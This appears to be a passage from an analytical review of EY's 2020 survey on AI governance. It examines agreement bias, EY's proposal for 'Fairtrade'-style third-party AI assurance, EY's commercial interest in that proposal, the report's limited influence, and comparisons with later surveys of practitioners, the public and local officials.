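More companies agreed than disagreed with each of the seven statements. On average, 60% agreed and 15% disagreed (calculated from the exhibits). One possible reason is agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. The pattern does not prove this, because six of the seven statements favor companies or cast doubt on regulation, and companies had reasons to agree with those sincerely.

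The statement that regulators understand AI is the most informative one here, if its wording in the chart is correct. It is the only one that favors regulators, yet companies agreed with it more than with any other except the claim that companies use AI to benefit society. Based on the percentages, at least 18% of companies must have agreed both that regulators understand AI and that regulating it is impossible. A company could consistently hold both views, but respondents who agreed automatically would have given the same answers.

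Agreement bias would have to be very common to explain all of companies' support for self-regulation. About 43% of companies would have to have agreed automatically for the rest to be evenly split (a calculation from the exhibits). A smaller bias could still have made the 59% support figure too high. Agreement bias could more easily explain why more companies agreed than disagreed that AI is impossible to regulate, since 29% agreeing automatically would be enough to leave the rest evenly split.

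## What influence did the report have, and do other surveys agree?

EY used the survey to argue that independent third parties should check companies' AI, in addition to government rules, industry standards and self-regulation. Outside checks have since gained official support in some places, but there is little sign that the survey contributed to this. Later surveys support its finding that policymakers favored regulation, but cast doubt on the idea that people in industry neglect fairness.

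### A "Fairtrade" label for AI

EY wanted policymakers and companies to make rules together, but expected distrust to make this difficult. It therefore proposed independent third parties as go-betweens. These would know more about the technology than policymakers did, and people might trust them more than they trusted tech companies. They would check that companies followed the rules and show the result with a simple label, similar to "Fairtrade" or "Organic".

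The survey provides little support for this proposal. None of the published statements covered whether respondents would trust an outside checker. When asked to forecast who would lead AI governance, at most 8% of policymakers and 14% of companies chose "independent auditor" (a calculation from the exhibits). These figures are not evidence against the proposal, because an auditor can be useful without leading AI governance.

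A better argument for outside checks is that companies have a stake in the results of their own checks. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), makes this argument. It also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is whether something deserves to be trusted. EY mostly treated policymakers' distrust of companies as a problem to solve, but if some companies deserved it, persuading policymakers to trust them would have made things worse.

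A label also needs an agreed standard. CDEI noted that early sustainability certification looked at farming practices, which are easier to observe than environmental effects. It suggested that AI standards similarly begin with how organizations manage their systems. Job applicants could learn from such a label that a recruiter followed a sound process, but not whether the algorithm had treated them fairly. CDEI thought a universal standard for fairness very unlikely, and fairness was the principle on which EY's two groups differed most.

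### EY's interest in outside checks

EY sells assurance, in which an outside body checks something and reports the result. The closing pages of the 2020 report described EY as a leader in assurance, but the report did not mention this commercial interest where it recommended third parties.

Kissin (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch AI assurance services. The firms hoped to repeat the profits they had made from auditing companies' environmental, social and governance data. Two months later, EY (2025) announced a policy paper on AI assessments, written with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA). In the announcement, an EY executive described growing demand for "trust services that align with EY's existing capabilities".

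This interest is a reason to ask how the checkers would stay independent, but it does not make the recommendation wrong. CDEI reached a similar conclusion, although it also hoped that AI assurance would become a large British industry. It warned of "ethics washing", in which companies commission only the checks that help their reputation. As an example of how checking can fail, it cited the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

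The paper with ACCA, EY's *AI assessments* (2025), is more cautious than the 2020 report. It describes three kinds of assessment:

- Governance assessments look at how a company manages its AI.
- Conformity assessments test whether a system meets laws or standards.
- Performance assessments measure qualities such as accuracy.

EY and ACCA acknowledge that many assessment schemes do not clearly define what the assessor should examine, by what method, or against what criteria. Some are also unclear about assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest. Words such as "fairness" and "transparency" are ambiguous unless a scheme defines them further. A correct result can go out of date because a model's outputs may change over time.

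Hiring is one of the survey's 12 use cases, and a single label for hiring tools could not easily cover New York City, Colorado and Illinois. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but its rules for measuring bias differ from those in the two states. EY and ACCA also ask policymakers to explain the limits of assessments to the public, which is hard to do with a simple label.

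The paper suggests that assessors could use ISAE 3000, an existing international standard for assurance work, and gives the accounting profession's code of ethics as a model for holding them accountable. These may be sensible choices, but they would favor accounting firms, which already work this way.

### Who took up the findings?

Most of the traceable coverage appeared in the trade press in the weeks after the report came out. Business Review repeated EY's press release almost word for word, as did MESA's *EY*, a notice on a media industry site. The press release did not mention the label. Neither did *Bridging the AI trust gap*, a later summary from EY's Irish firm, or the article by Curtis and colleagues for The Future Society, which passed on the report's advice to companies. Biometric Update, a specialist news site, was one of the few outlets to report the idea, in *Efforts to understand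 impact of AI on society put pressure on biometrics*.

Some of the findings changed as others repeated them. In its press release, EY presented the answers on who would lead AI governance as a forecast. Edwards, in *EY Study*, an article for a business news site, presented them as a preference, reporting that 6% of policymakers agreed the private sector *should* lead.

EY's press release also said both groups agreed that AI governance needed a multi-stakeholder approach, and Biometric Update repeated this. But the survey question already assumed such an approach, so the answers cannot show that either group thought it necessary.

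EY presented the findings in November 2020 at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. According to Digital Watch's *How do you embed trust and confidence in AI?* (2020), Catherine Kummer of EY told the session about the gaps the survey found on fairness and innovation. Other speakers raised different issues, such as who is responsible when AI developed in one part of the world causes harm in another, and the account records no response from them to the survey. Ansgar Koene, also of EY, spoke at the session and later helped write the 2025 paper.

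CDEI published the British roadmap 17 months after EY's report and made a similar case, but the extended version does not mention the survey. CDEI says it drew on literature reviews, discussions with experts and pilot projects. The extended version does use EY's phrase "infrastructure of trust", but in describing the aims of ForHumanity, a nonprofit that develops rules for AI audits.

In the foreword to a shorter version of the report published by CDEI, a minister called for something similar to "kitemarking", a reference to the British quality mark for products. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* has since set out plans to expand the market for outside checks. But auditing and product labels were already familiar in other industries, so officials could easily have come up with these ideas without EY.

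There is also little sign that the survey became well known among researchers. Two years later, Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed AI practitioners and lawmakers and wrote that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first empirical study of both groups. This may be correct on a narrow reading, since EY surveyed companies rather than individual practitioners, but it suggests that the researchers either did not know of EY's work or did not consider it comparable.

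None of these sources credits the survey with changing a law or policy. EY may have influenced clients or officials in private, but there is no public evidence of it.

### Do other surveys agree?

Khan and colleagues' survey is the closest to EY's in design. Two other surveys each cover one side of EY's comparison. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared people who work on AI with the American public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in counties, cities and townships. All three surveys collected their answers by mid-2023, so they are better for checking EY's findings than for describing opinion in 2026.

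| Survey | Respondents | Method |
|---|---|---|
| EY | 71 policymakers and 284 companies | Ranked five of 11 principles for each use case |
| Khan and colleagues | 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries | Rated each of 21 principles separately |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 516 members of the US public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners | Chose five of 12 values, rated values in specific settings, and chose between values in conflict |
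| Hatz and colleagues | 524 local US officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 | Gave their views on AI's effects, regulation and specific policies |

**Khan and colleagues found more agreement between lawmakers and practitioners than EY found between policymakers and companies.** Lawmakers and practitioners ranked the 21 principles in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For EY's two groups, the correlation is only about 0.4 in each of the two use cases with published scores (calculated from the exhibits). Overall, Khan and colleagues' respondents put transparency first (78%), followed by accountability (72%) and privacy (70%).

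The difference in method may explain much of this. Khan and colleagues' respondents could call every principle important, while EY's had to choose between principles. People can agree that fairness and privacy both matter and still disagree about which should come first at an airport check-in. EY also published scores only for use cases with unusually large gaps.

Lawmakers ranked fairness fifth and practitioners ranked it seventh, a difference in the same direction as EY's result. But the paper's group sizes, 29 lawmakers and 52 practitioners, add up to 81 people rather than 99, so it is unclear which group favored fairness more. Calculated from the paper's counts with those group sizes, 72% of lawmakers and 75% of practitioners endorsed fairness. If the practitioners were instead the other 70 respondents, their figure falls to 56%. The "lawmakers" also included lawyers, who may have no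 role in making policy.

The practitioners seemed more open to regulation than the companies EY surveyed. They ranked the lack of legal frameworks and the lack of monitoring bodies joint second among 15 obstacles to ethical AI, while most of the companies preferred self-regulation. Engineers may want clear rules even if their company's management does not.

**Jakesch and colleagues' results support one of EY's findings about industry and complicate another.** AI practitioners spread their choices more evenly than the public did, much as EY's companies had. The researchers excluded people who failed more than one attention check, so careless answers are a less likely explanation here. Practitioners also rated most of the values less important than the public did, a difference EY's rankings could not have measured.

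However, practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did. This suggests that people who build AI are not generally indifferent to fairness, although it does not show how they compare with policymakers. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, and 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public sample. Political leaning explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. The practitioners also gave their own views, which may have differed from their employers' priorities.

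The results for the public cast doubt on EY's warning that companies out of step with policymakers also risked misreading what consumers wanted. In the US public sample, 76% put safety among their five most important values, and more than 60% chose privacy. When privacy and fairness conflicted, most respondents put privacy first. The companies EY surveyed had also favored privacy and safety, so their priorities may have been closer to the public's than policymakers' were. This comparison is tentative because the two surveys used different lists and definitions, and one covered only the United States.

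**Hatz and colleagues' results are consistent with EY's finding that policymakers wanted government rules.** Support for regulating AI rose from 56% of local officials in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. Because opinion can shift this much in a year, EY's figures from 2019 and 2020 may no longer reflect policymakers' views. The policymakers EY surveyed may also have been divided along political lines, but EY published no breakdown by political affiliation.

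Among officials, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, but only 52% favored auditing hiring systems for bias, the policy closest to EY's third-party proposal.

Hatz and colleagues also asked officials directly about their own knowledge, whereas EY had inferred its policymakers' knowledge from indirect questions. Of the officials, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. This fits EY's suggestion that policymakers lacked technical knowledge, but the two groups are only roughly comparable, because most of these officials did not expect to make decisions about AI soon, while EY's policymakers had picked the use cases they knew best.

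None of the three surveys compared what policymakers and companies thought of each other, so they cannot confirm or refute EY's trust gap.

### Executives and consumers

EY (2025) returned to the subject of misalignment, this time comparing executives with consumers instead of policymakers. It surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and 63% thought they were well aligned with consumers on AI. But consumers were, on average, more than twice as worried about a range of problems. For example, 58% of consumers were concerned that organizations would not hold themselves accountable for harmful uses of AI, compared with 23% of executives.

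This gap is in how worried people were, whereas the 2020 gap was in which principles each group put first. An executive and a customer might both rank privacy first, even if only the customer was worried about it. The consumer figures also came from a separate survey, which EY's *How responsible AI can unlock your competitive edge* describes as covering 15,060 people in 15 countries. Differences between countries could account for part of the gap.

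Executives may not have been as wrong about consumers as EY suggested. The 63% figure covered both perceptions and use of AI, and the groups were much closer on use. For instance, 63% of consumers and 57% of executives saw value in using AI to automate routine tasks.

Answers also varied by job. On average, 38% of chief executives were concerned about the issues in the survey, compared with 23% to 28% of people in other senior roles and 53% of consumers. The mix of job titles could therefore have affected the company scores in the 2020 survey, but EY didn't include that mix in its report.

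Georgia CEO's *EY Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of consumers in EY's 2026 survey had used AI in the previous six months and 16% had used systems that act without human intervention. Among British respondents, 43% trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively and 41% trusted the government to do so, according to City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss*. A survey of consumers cannot show whether policymakers and companies have moved closer together since 2020.
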